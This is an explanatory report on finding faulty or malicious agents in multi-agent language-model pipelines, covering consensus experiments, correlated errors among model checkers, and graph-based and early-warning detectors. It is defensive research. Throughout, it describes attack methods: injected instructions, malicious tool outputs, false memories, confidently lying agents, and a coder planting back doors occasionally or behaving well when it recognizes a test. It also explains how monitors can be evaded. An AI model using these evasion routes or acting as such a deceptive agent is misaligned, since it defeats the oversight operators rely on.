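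Hardware researchers also faced imperfect tests. Lee and Shin describe methods that never label a working unit faulty but may miss faulty ones, and probabilistic methods that identify the units most likely to be faulty, without guarantees. The probabilistic methods usually need error rates for testers and faulty units, and Lee and Shin say that obtaining those rates in real computers is an unsolved problem. The probabilistic methods that allow for imperfect tests also assume that different testers' results are independent, which may not be true of similar models.

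Outputs also vary between runs, so a reviewer may approve a piece of code on one run and reject it on the next. Repeating the test several times averages out random variation but doesn't help if the reviewer consistently misses the fault. The variation also undermines a version of the PMC model in which units do the same task and compare results. Thulasiraman and Su explain that this version assumes a sound unit and a faulty one always disagree. Two honest coders will often write different programs for the same request, so a disagreement between them is weak evidence against either.

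A bad member may also misbehave only occasionally. Suppose the coder inserts a back door in 1 task out of 50 and the tester detects every back door in the tasks it inspects. Inspecting one random task finds a back door 2% of the time, and inspecting ten finds at least one 18% of the time. The tester must inspect about 150 tasks for a 95% chance of finding one. Intermittent faults were also a serious problem for hardware. Lee and Shin cite studies in which more than 80% of faults in real systems were transient or intermittent. Unlike a broken processor, a bad coder could behave well whenever it recognized a test.

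Finally, the number of bad members can grow during a run. An operator chooses *t* when designing the tests, but injected text can later pass from the coder to the reviewer. Once three of the shop's five members are bad, no arrangement of tests guarantees the right answer. Thulasiraman and Su mention a partial remedy, safe diagnosis, which can identify up to *t* faulty units and still detect that something is wrong when there are somewhat more. The pattern 1,1,1 in the ring of three gives this kind of warning, but unreliably.

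### Can models agree on a number?

Byzantine agreement also assumes that sound members follow the procedure exactly. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested how well language models reach agreement just by talking. In groups of 4, 8 or 16, each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the agents exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds. A group succeeded if at least two-thirds voted to stop and every honest agent then held the same number, which had to be one of the honest agents' starting numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another.

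Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in only 15.8%. Groups of 4 succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%). Mentioning that malicious agents might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were present. Adding one to four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones lowered success much further. Groups that failed mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad value, so a bad member in such a group would show up as a stalled decision more often than as a wrong one.

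A fixed rule outside the model can fix much of this. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave 15 honest agents a similar task and added malicious agents that pushed the numbers up or down. In theory, a suitable procedure can tolerate up to seven malicious agents. At one setting, with two malicious agents, the models agreed in only 1 of 10 trials. The researchers then added a filter from classical consensus theory. If there may be *B* malicious agents, software removes the *B* highest and *B* lowest proposals before each honest agent sees them. With the filter, all 10 trials succeeded. The filter also worked in every trial when it allowed for six malicious agents but there were actually zero, two or four. This matters because an operator seldom knows the exact number.

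With two malicious agents, the baseline success rate without the filter was 80%, 10% or 0%, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the models' outputs. Each figure comes from only ten trials with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and current models may do better. The test also favored the filter, which removes extreme values, because the malicious agents pushed toward extremes. As Anand and Pappas acknowledge, an adversary whose proposals stayed within the honest range could get past it. The filter also requires outputs that can be ordered from lowest to highest, and three coders' versions of a payment page have no such order.

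### Voting by confidence

For answers that aren't numbers, a group could give more weight to members that are more likely to be right. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CP-WBFT, a voting scheme based on this idea. Each agent answers a question and gets a confidence score, either by being asked how sure it is or from an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state. The agent then adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor's score is higher, and the group picks the answer with the highest average confidence.

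The paper claims that the scheme works even when six of the seven agents (85.7%) are faulty. With activation probes and every agent connected to every other, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.3% to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. The group's final answer was right every time in all the network shapes tested, but fewer individual agents were right where connections were sparse. In a star network with a faulty agent at the center, only 28.6% of agents ended up with the right answer.

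These results don't overturn the one-third limit on Byzantine members, because the six "malicious" agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. They ran on a weaker model than the one honest agent, for example GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4o mini. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per subject, chosen because the stronger model usually answered them correctly and the weaker one didn't. Even so, in the fully connected mathematics test that relied on stated confidence, 70% of all initial answers were correct, so at least 65% of the malicious agents' answers must have been correct. On the safety questions, the group chose correctly only 30% of the time when it used stated confidence. The experiment shows that a group can find its one competent member when more competent members are also more confident.

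Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that a dishonest agent can claim to be certain. They tested CP-WBFT with dishonest agents that gave poor answers and reported a confidence of 1.0. They proposed an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which no agent reports confidence. Each agent scores its own answer and its neighbors' answers, discards up to a set number of those it rates below its own, and answers again after seeing the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

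Most of the tests had four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one liar. The test on HMMT-25, a competition mathematics problem set, had four strong agents and three liars. The table gives the strong honest agents' accuracy before and after discussion in fully connected groups.

| Questions | Strong model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from the MATH test set | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
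| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A single agent that lied confidently was enough to make CP-WBFT fail, and using a much better model didn't help. On HMMT-25, a majority of the honest agents reached the right answer on 93.3% of problems with SAC and 10.0% with CP-WBFT. This weakness applies most directly to self-reported confidence. An operator who probes a member's activations doesn't have to rely on self-reports, but the probe would have to work on a member that is trying to deceive.

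SAC does much better, but in four of the five rows the strong agents finished slightly worse than they started. For them, it mainly limited the harm from the group's influence. Weak agents gained more, with their accuracy on the 100 MATH problems rising from 26% to 34%. With seven agents and six rounds, the protocol takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven calls for seven independent answers. If the operator already knows which model is strongest, asking it alone may be just as accurate and take fewer calls.

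SAC also depends on the agents' ability to recognize a right answer. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent can discard correct answers and keep its own wrong one. They tested only one kind of lying agent, on questions with a single correct answer. SAC drops suspicious answers without identifying the agent that gave them, so the operator would still have to work out which agent to remove.

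Jo and Park use separate agents to answer questions and to score the answers. Each scoring agent rates every answer on five criteria. The system combines the ratings with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which a few extreme ratings have little effect on. On 100 hard multiple-choice questions, the method got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two forms of voting. The voting results are rough estimates, because Jo and Park assumed which answer each vote would select instead of running the votes.

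Jo and Park then took one example with eight honest evaluators and added dishonest ones, which gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. With six dishonest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer, but with seven it chose the bad one, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. The honest evaluators could easily mark down the bad answer because it contained obvious advertising and altered numbers. They would probably disagree more about a subtle back door in the shop's code, which would give dishonest evaluators more influence.

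### Learning which source lies

None of these voting experiments tested whether a model could learn from experience that one particular peer is unreliable. Anthropic's test with four scouts, one of which lies, comes closer. Anthropic compared the models receiving the scouts' reports with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports and ignores contradictions. "Learn who lies" drops a scout's reports once they have contradicted those of two other scouts.

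The second policy applies the 2*t* + 1 rule with *t* = 1. If scout A contradicts only scout B, either could be lying. If A contradicts both B and C about things they all observed, either A is lying or both B and C are, so with only one liar it must be A. The policy therefore requires overlapping reports and at most one liar. It also requires that honest scouts never make mistakes, which was true of these scripted scouts but wouldn't be true of the shop's tester.

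In all four scenarios, newer Claude models closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and knowing who lies. However, Anthropic measured the listener's decisions, not whether it could name the liar. A listener might choose the right route by relying on the report that seemed most plausible, without concluding that a particular scout was dishonest. An operator who wanted to remove the liar would have to ask the listener to name it and measure how often the answer was right.

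Telling the models to be more suspicious may not be the best solution. Anthropic warns that more skepticism would help against liars but would make groups worse at listening to a lone member with important evidence. In the study by Berdoz and colleagues, the warning about malicious agents also did harm when every agent was honest. The shop could instead change what its members can observe. If the tester and the reviewer could both see the coder's test logs, a false report from any one of the three would contradict the other two, and the shop could identify its source.

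## Do similar models miss the same faults?

Suppose three reviewers read every change to the shop's code, and each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if none of the three can recognize a certain 5% of faults, each can still miss 10% overall, while together they miss about 5%, or 50 times as many. Adding a fourth reviewer who can't recognize those faults either would barely change that figure. The probabilistic methods for imperfect testers assume independence, so an operator who relies on them needs to know how often models miss the same faults.

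Comparing reviewers two at a time may not show how often they all miss the same fault. Suppose there are three reviewers and each pair jointly misses 5% of faults. All three might miss the same 5%, so those faults get past everyone. Or each pair might miss a different 5%, and the third reviewer always catches what the other two miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail at once.

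### Programs written apart that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the finished versions vote on each output. Software engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently, so that voting would make the output reliable. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested for this independence in 1986. Without contacting one another, 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

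The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work by the same team traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations. The students had not copied from anyone, but they made the same mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 cases. In the million-input test, at least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all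 three languages. A reviewer with the same misconception would presumably approve the code.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two good programs can easily outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't remove a mistake that two of the three members share.

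### How often language models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from bad answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, partly because the test itself was flawed.

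A panel of judges can therefore be much less reliable than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families (a family is one developer's line of related models) on whether one sentence follows from another. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, almost the same as the blind spot in the three-reviewer example. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent.

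Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *c*, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better, on every dataset. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes, and on a different task, picking the better of two answers, it was worth 2.0.

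On harder tasks, there are also some problems that every model in the pool gets wrong. Chen found that 67 models all failed 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), and that 18 models all failed 5 of 63 difficult programming problems (7.9%). Chen also gave models 79 science questions as multiple choice, and at least one model answered each question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed the same 10 questions. Reviewing code is more like writing an answer than choosing one, so multiple-choice tests probably make a group of checkers look safer than it is.

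In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting. They collected programs from 12 models for 224 contest problems and discarded those that failed basic tests. Single programs were fully correct 88% of the time, and groups of five that voted were correct 91% of the time. Groups that mixed models got 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, while groups from a single model got 24%. Shared failures were more common on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which is where a reviewer's help matters most.

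How similar two models are depends heavily on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviation scores on 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90 with one another. Yet in Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most closely correlated errors of all 36 pairs, at 0.60. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts on 568 questions, Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.74, versus the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. The studies used different measures and probably different model versions, but a team can't assume that a low figure from one task holds for code review.

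### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

Similar models seem to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even when the models had different developers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared each model only with models from other developers, and their similarity score subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the two models' accuracy.

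In code, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, and that the pairs with the most similar failures were weak models. They suggest that stronger models avoid the simple errors that weaker ones share. Programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

These results are compatible, because choosing the same wrong option is different from failing the same test. None of the three studies included the best models of late 2026, so the trend may have changed. A more capable checker should miss fewer faults, but the faults it misses may increasingly be ones that other capable checkers miss too.

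### Leniency toward similar models

A judge can favor similar models simply because it makes the same mistakes they do and so marks their wrong answers as correct. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

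Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

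*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 18 models from six families. It measured how much more often two models fail together than the difficulty of the question predicts, with more weight on easy questions. The more two models' failures overlapped, the more one tended to endorse the other's wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5.

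These three studies used questions with known answers. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that encounter planted instructions, comes closer to monitoring a pipeline. Its judge was 2.4 percentage points more lenient toward agents from its own family, a small effect compared with the differences between the agents. Three judges from different families disagreed on 9.1% of 2,996 runs. When one judge scored 388 runs a second time, its verdict changed on nearly 10% of them, so much of the disagreement between families could be random variation rather than useful diversity.

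### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model can behave alike even when there is no right answer. In one of Anthropic's experiments from August 2026, 18 of 30 agents building a game named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

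Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around them. If all three are alike and one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

This gives the shop good reason to distrust a vote among three coders with the same model and instructions. It is weaker evidence about a reviewer, whose instructions differ from the coder's. A branch name can't be wrong, so choosing one doesn't test whether agents miss the same faults. Anthropic didn't report whether the agents overlooked the same faults or whether a mixed group would have done better.

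Giving the models different instructions may not help much, though. Nogueira and colleagues tried three styles of prompt and found almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. Kohli reworded the judges' instructions and reversed the order of the options, and the panel was still worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

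### Is a checker from another developer better?

The measured gain from pairing models of different families is small. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared pairs drawn from 15 models in five families. They used activation probes to read whether each model accepted a claim as true, then counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false one. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered much more than whether the two models came from the same family.

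The reason is that joint misses depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two checkers miss shares *p* and *q* of faults, and their misses have correlation *c*, the share that both miss is

*pq* + *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

The table applies this formula to some hypothetical checkers, using the correlations from the first type of probe.

| Second checker | First misses | Second misses | Correlation | Both miss |
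|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| Same family | 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Another family, equally good | 10% | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Another family, weaker | 10% | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% |
| Fully independent | 10% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.0% |

At these correlations, a checker from another family loses its advantage once it misses about 15% of faults. It would still catch some faults that the first checker misses, as long as a flag from either one is enough to stop the work. That rule also adds the second checker's false alarms to those of the first.

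Under majority voting, weaker models can outvote a better one. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On the harder questions, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member of the group. When the models were about equally good, a varied group of three beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to checkers whose errors overlapped with those of the other checkers or of the model they were judging, and gained 3.5 points over a simple majority. An operator needs tasks with known answers to set these weights.

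Models from separate developers may also have training in common. Kuai and colleagues point to overlapping training text, similar alignment methods, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A vague specification can cause shared faults too, since otherwise unrelated models may misread it in the same way. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures they studied to an ambiguity in the original experiment's specification.

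All of these studies measured honest mistakes, and none measured how much a checker from a different model family improves the detection of deliberate sabotage. The case for using a checker from a different developer is stronger when the danger is altered weights or a goal learned in training, because an outside checker is less likely to share the problem. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the ones they watch, ideally from different families, because the same situation can cause many copies of a model to go wrong at once. Anderson adds that using a different family is still unusual.

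The shop could test its own checkers by planting known faults and counting how many get past every checker. It would need to plant many faults to estimate the rate precisely. Chen's 5 joint failures in 63 programming problems, for example, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2.6% to 17.6%.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require known answers. The shop would ask each checker about two opposite claims, such as "this change lets more people see customer data" and "this change does not let more people see customer data". If two checkers both accept both claims, they have certainly both accepted the same false one. But if they both accept the false claim and reject the true one, each checker's answers are consistent, so the test misses the shared error.

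## Can message traffic reveal the bad model?

A checker that judges whether the coder's work is correct may miss the same faults the coder missed. A detector can instead look for a model that communicates unusually. Researchers have long used this approach, called graph anomaly detection, to search for fraud in financial and social networks. Since 2025, several groups have applied it to pipelines of language models, using the message traffic as the network.

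### From messages to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them. Each member of the pipeline is a node, and an edge runs from each member to every member it sends messages to. In the shop's pipeline, edges run from the planner to the coder, from the coder to the tester and the reviewer, from the tester to the reviewer, and from the reviewer to the deployer.

An embedding model, usually a small language model such as Sentence-BERT, then converts each message into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A node's vector represents what that member has written, and some designs also give each edge a vector representing the messages sent along it.

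Most designs then pass the vectors through a graph neural network (GNN). Each layer updates a node's vector by combining it with its neighbors' vectors. After two layers, the deployer's vector reflects some of what the coder wrote, even though the coder never messages the deployer.

Finally, the detector scores each node. If trained on labelled attacks, it can estimate the probability that the member is bad. Otherwise, the score can measure how much the member differs from the others, or how badly a network trained on normal runs reconstructs the member's vector.

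In round 1 of this example, only the coder falsely claims that the head of engineering has waived the security check. In round 2, the reviewer and the deployer repeat the claim. To keep the arithmetic short, each member's vector has only two numbers, one for how much its text concerns the website change and one for how much it concerns permissions. (The numbers in real vectors have no such simple meaning.) The detector compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It averages each member's similarity to the other four.

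| Member | Vector in round 1 | Average similarity | Vector in round 2 | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.77 |
| Coder | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.67 | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.80 |
| Tester | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.90 | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.76 |
| Reviewer | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.93 | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.86 |
| Deployer | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.92 | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.86 |

In round 1, the coder clearly stands out. In round 2, the tester is the least typical member, even though it has done nothing wrong. A detector that compares members with one another therefore needs to act before most of them accept the false claim.

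### Training with and without examples of attacks

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers. Groups of agents discussed questions for several rounds, and the researchers turned some of them into attackers using misleading instructions, malicious tool outputs or false memories. The detector uses a graph neural network, which takes as input vectors representing the agents' replies and the messages between them. After each round, it estimates the probability that each agent is under attack, and the system blocks further messages from the agents it flags.

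Wang and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which they define as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. After three rounds, G-Safeguard lowered this rate by an average of about 22 percentage points for misleading instructions on two sets of questions, 13 points for tool attacks and 16 points for false memories. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger groups, reducing the rate from 51% to 12% in a group of 65.

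G-Safeguard's main effect is to stop errors from spreading. In one test, a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answered commonsense questions. The attack success rate started at 29%, probably in part because the agents made ordinary mistakes. It rose to 46% without the defence and was 28% with it. But when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes, by 3 to 8 percentage points.

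Few operators have a collection of labelled attacks on their own pipeline. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on normal conversations only. It simulates bad agents by adding random noise to some of the vectors that represent replies, in proportion to each vector's size. For each agent, the detector combines its reply with the average reply of its neighbors and the average reply of the whole group. The detector learns to place normal agents close together and noisy ones far away. It then scores each agent by how much it differs from the rest, much as in the table above.

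BlindGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across the same three kinds of attack, compared with 0.94 to 1.00 for G-Safeguard. But G-Safeguard had been trained on labelled examples of the attacks it was tested on. When Miao and colleagues trained it on misleading instructions and tested it on false memories, its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.64, while BlindGuard's was 0.73 to 0.79. These lower figures are probably a better guide to what the shop should expect, because it can't know which attack it will face.

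A single vector for a long reply can also hide a few suspicious words. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with XG-Guard, which makes a vector for every token as well as for the whole reply. At both levels, it averages the vectors of all the agents to get the conversation's theme, then measures how far each agent is from it. XG-Guard also trains only on normal conversations, learning to match agents with the theme of their own conversation rather than another's.

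The word-level theme can drift toward an attacker's language, which would make the attacker look normal and the other agents look odd. XG-Guard therefore multiplies the word-level scores by their covariance with the whole-reply scores, then adds the result to the whole-reply scores. If the two sets of scores rank the agents in opposite orders, the covariance is negative, so multiplying by it reverses the word-level ranking.

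XG-Guard's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to just under 1.00 and was higher than BlindGuard's in every test. On tool attacks in a star-shaped network, removing the word-level scores lowered it from 0.99 to 0.91. Simply averaging the two kinds of score lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The word-level scores also show a human reviewer which words contributed most to an alarm. In one tool attack, XG-Guard highlighted "find the personal details". It sometimes highlights punctuation too, because a punctuation mark's vector can pick up meaning from nearby words.

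### Adding time, tools and prediction

In *GUARDIAN*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025) give each agent a new node in every round, with edges to the agents that read its reply in the next round. A graph neural network processes each round, and a second network combines the rounds. The system then tries to reconstruct the vectors representing the latest replies and the pattern of edges. It gives each node a suspicion score, which is higher when the reconstruction is worse. After each round, it removes the agent with the highest score. The system needs no separate training set because it learns from the earlier rounds of the discussion it is monitoring.

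Zhou and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on groups of four agents that debated questions. The tests covered honest errors that spread, one planted liar, and messages altered between agents. The agent GUARDIAN removed was faulty in 67% to 95% of cases, a measure that gives more weight to earlier rounds and counts honest agents that made mistakes as faulty. In one example, GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent after the first round and a mistaken one after the second, and the remaining two agreed on the right answer.

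With GPT-4o agents and one liar, accuracy on competition mathematics was 45% for an ordinary debate, 72% with GUARDIAN and 70% with DyLAN. DyLAN isn't a security defence but a method for choosing which agents to keep in a team. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing agents, and the comparison doesn't include removing one at random. Using messages from earlier rounds doesn't always help. On the same kind of problem with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of GUARDIAN that used only the current round did better in groups of six and seven agents.

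These detectors work mainly with what agents write to one another. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a graph that also includes tools, with an edge for each call an agent makes. Before a run, the system builds a graph of all permitted connections. An LLM then proposes expected behaviors and possible attack routes, which security experts correct. During the run, the system builds a second graph from what happens. Fixed rules check permissions, specialized models check individual messages and actions, and the system compares sequences of steps with its library of attack routes. If a route looks suspicious but no single step does, a person decides.

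In the shop, the permitted graph would have no edge from the coder to the deployer, so a direct message between them would raise an alarm even if its text looked ordinary. A tester that reported success without running anything would have no edge to the testing software. Detecting this would require a rule that every test report follow a test run.

The SentinelAgent paper, by He and colleagues, reports two case studies but no detection rates. In one, SentinelAgent detected two staged attacks on an email assistant. In the other, it detected a malicious request to run code in Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system. These results show that the design can work on systems with distinct roles and real tools, but not how often it fails. An early idea was to treat any unexpected route as an attack, but this would have caused too many false alarms. The system also depends on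 the soundness of SentinelAgent and the infrastructure that supplies its evidence.

All of these detectors can respond too late. If the coder has already sent customer data to an outsider, isolating the coder doesn't bring the data back. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines a message before delivery. It attaches the message's vector to the intended recipient's node and passes the graph through a GNN, with each layer representing a round of communication. This gives a rough forecast of each agent's state and of the system as a whole. A network trained on normal runs then reconstructs those states, and large errors suggest that the message would push the system into an unusual state.

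The alarm threshold comes from the reconstruction errors in normal runs:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD is the median distance of those errors from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the errors follow a bell curve. In that case, about 0.13% of normal scores would exceed the threshold. With eight agents there are nine scores to check, one per agent and one for the whole system, so SAIGuard could stop up to about 1.2% of harmless messages.

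Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard with eight agents and three attack instances, using the three kinds of attack from the earlier studies as well as altered messages. SAIGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 34.6% to 5.4%. The average was 16.5% with XG-Guard, 17.4% with G-Safeguard and 20.3% with BlindGuard. SAIGuard also raised task accuracy from 64% to 90%.

SAIGuard also had an F1 score of 0.987 on a set of memory attacks. F1 combines precision and recall:

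F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Without the simulated communication, SAIGuard's F1 was still 0.960, so most of its ability to recognize bad messages in that test didn't depend on forecasting their effects.

SAIGuard blocks malicious messages from outside the system. If someone alters a message between two honest agents, it discards the altered version and asks the sender to write the message again. Neither response suits a coder with a bad goal of its own, since asking that coder for a new message gives it another chance to deceive the reviewer.

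The table compares the six designs. The first three share the same three kinds of attack: misleading instructions, malicious tool outputs and false memories.

| Design | What it learns from | Attacks tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Conversations with labelled attackers | The three shared kinds | Average attack success 13 to 22 points lower |
| BlindGuard | Normal conversations, with artificial noise | The three shared kinds | AUROC 0.60 to 0.94 |
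| XG-Guard | Normal conversations | The three shared kinds | AUROC 0.87 to nearly 1.00 |
| GUARDIAN | Earlier rounds of the same discussion | One liar, altered messages; also honest errors | A faulty agent removed in 67% to 95% of cases, weighted toward early rounds |
| SentinelAgent | Expert-corrected rules and attack routes, plus ready-made checking models | Staged attacks on two systems | Detected the staged attacks; no rates |
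| SAIGuard | Normal runs | The three shared kinds, plus altered messages | Average attack success 34.6% → 5.4% |

### How early can an alarm come?

Some attacks take several steps, which gives a detector time to respond before the harm occurs. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, July 2026) studies an attack that spreads parts of a malicious program across several agents. The program can run only after the agents finish and an outside component puts the parts together. The paper's detector reads the log of the agents' reasoning, actions and tool results as the run proceeds. It has to recognize an attack from partial traffic, as message-graph detectors do, but it doesn't build a graph.

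The researchers recorded 2,082 runs with five language models and two sets of tools. The attack succeeded in 428 runs. Another 553 contained parts of the program that were never combined, and the remaining 1,101 contained no parts of it.

The detector flagged almost no runs before the first injection. After injections began, it flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left in the run. Its false-alarm rate was 1.1% on runs without injected material.

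Across all runs the researchers counted as safe, however, the false-alarm rate was 27.6%. Nearly all of these alarms came from runs in which the attack had started but failed. By these figures, the detector flagged about 80% of the failed attacks. An operator would probably want to know about failed attacks, so counting these alarms as false makes the detector look worse than it is. The 1.1% rate is more relevant for ordinary work, although most alarms would still be false if attacks were rare.

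An operator can reduce false alarms by accepting later warnings. A version of the detector trained on complete runs, with a strict threshold, had a false-alarm rate of 2.5% across all safe runs. It flagged 86% of the successful attacks, with a median of three steps left.

Twelve steps is a long warning for runs that average 14 steps. The warning was that long because the injections usually began near the start and the harm could occur only after the run ended. The shop would get no such warning from a coder that can delete a database with one command. The shop would also need a trusted component that can stop the run before anything uses its output. The detector was trained on examples of this same attack, so the timing may be different for other attacks.

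### What the tests measure

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the attackers, and the agents answered questions with known answers over a few fixed rounds. This setup makes scoring easy, but it may also make the bad agents easier to find than they would be in a real pipeline.

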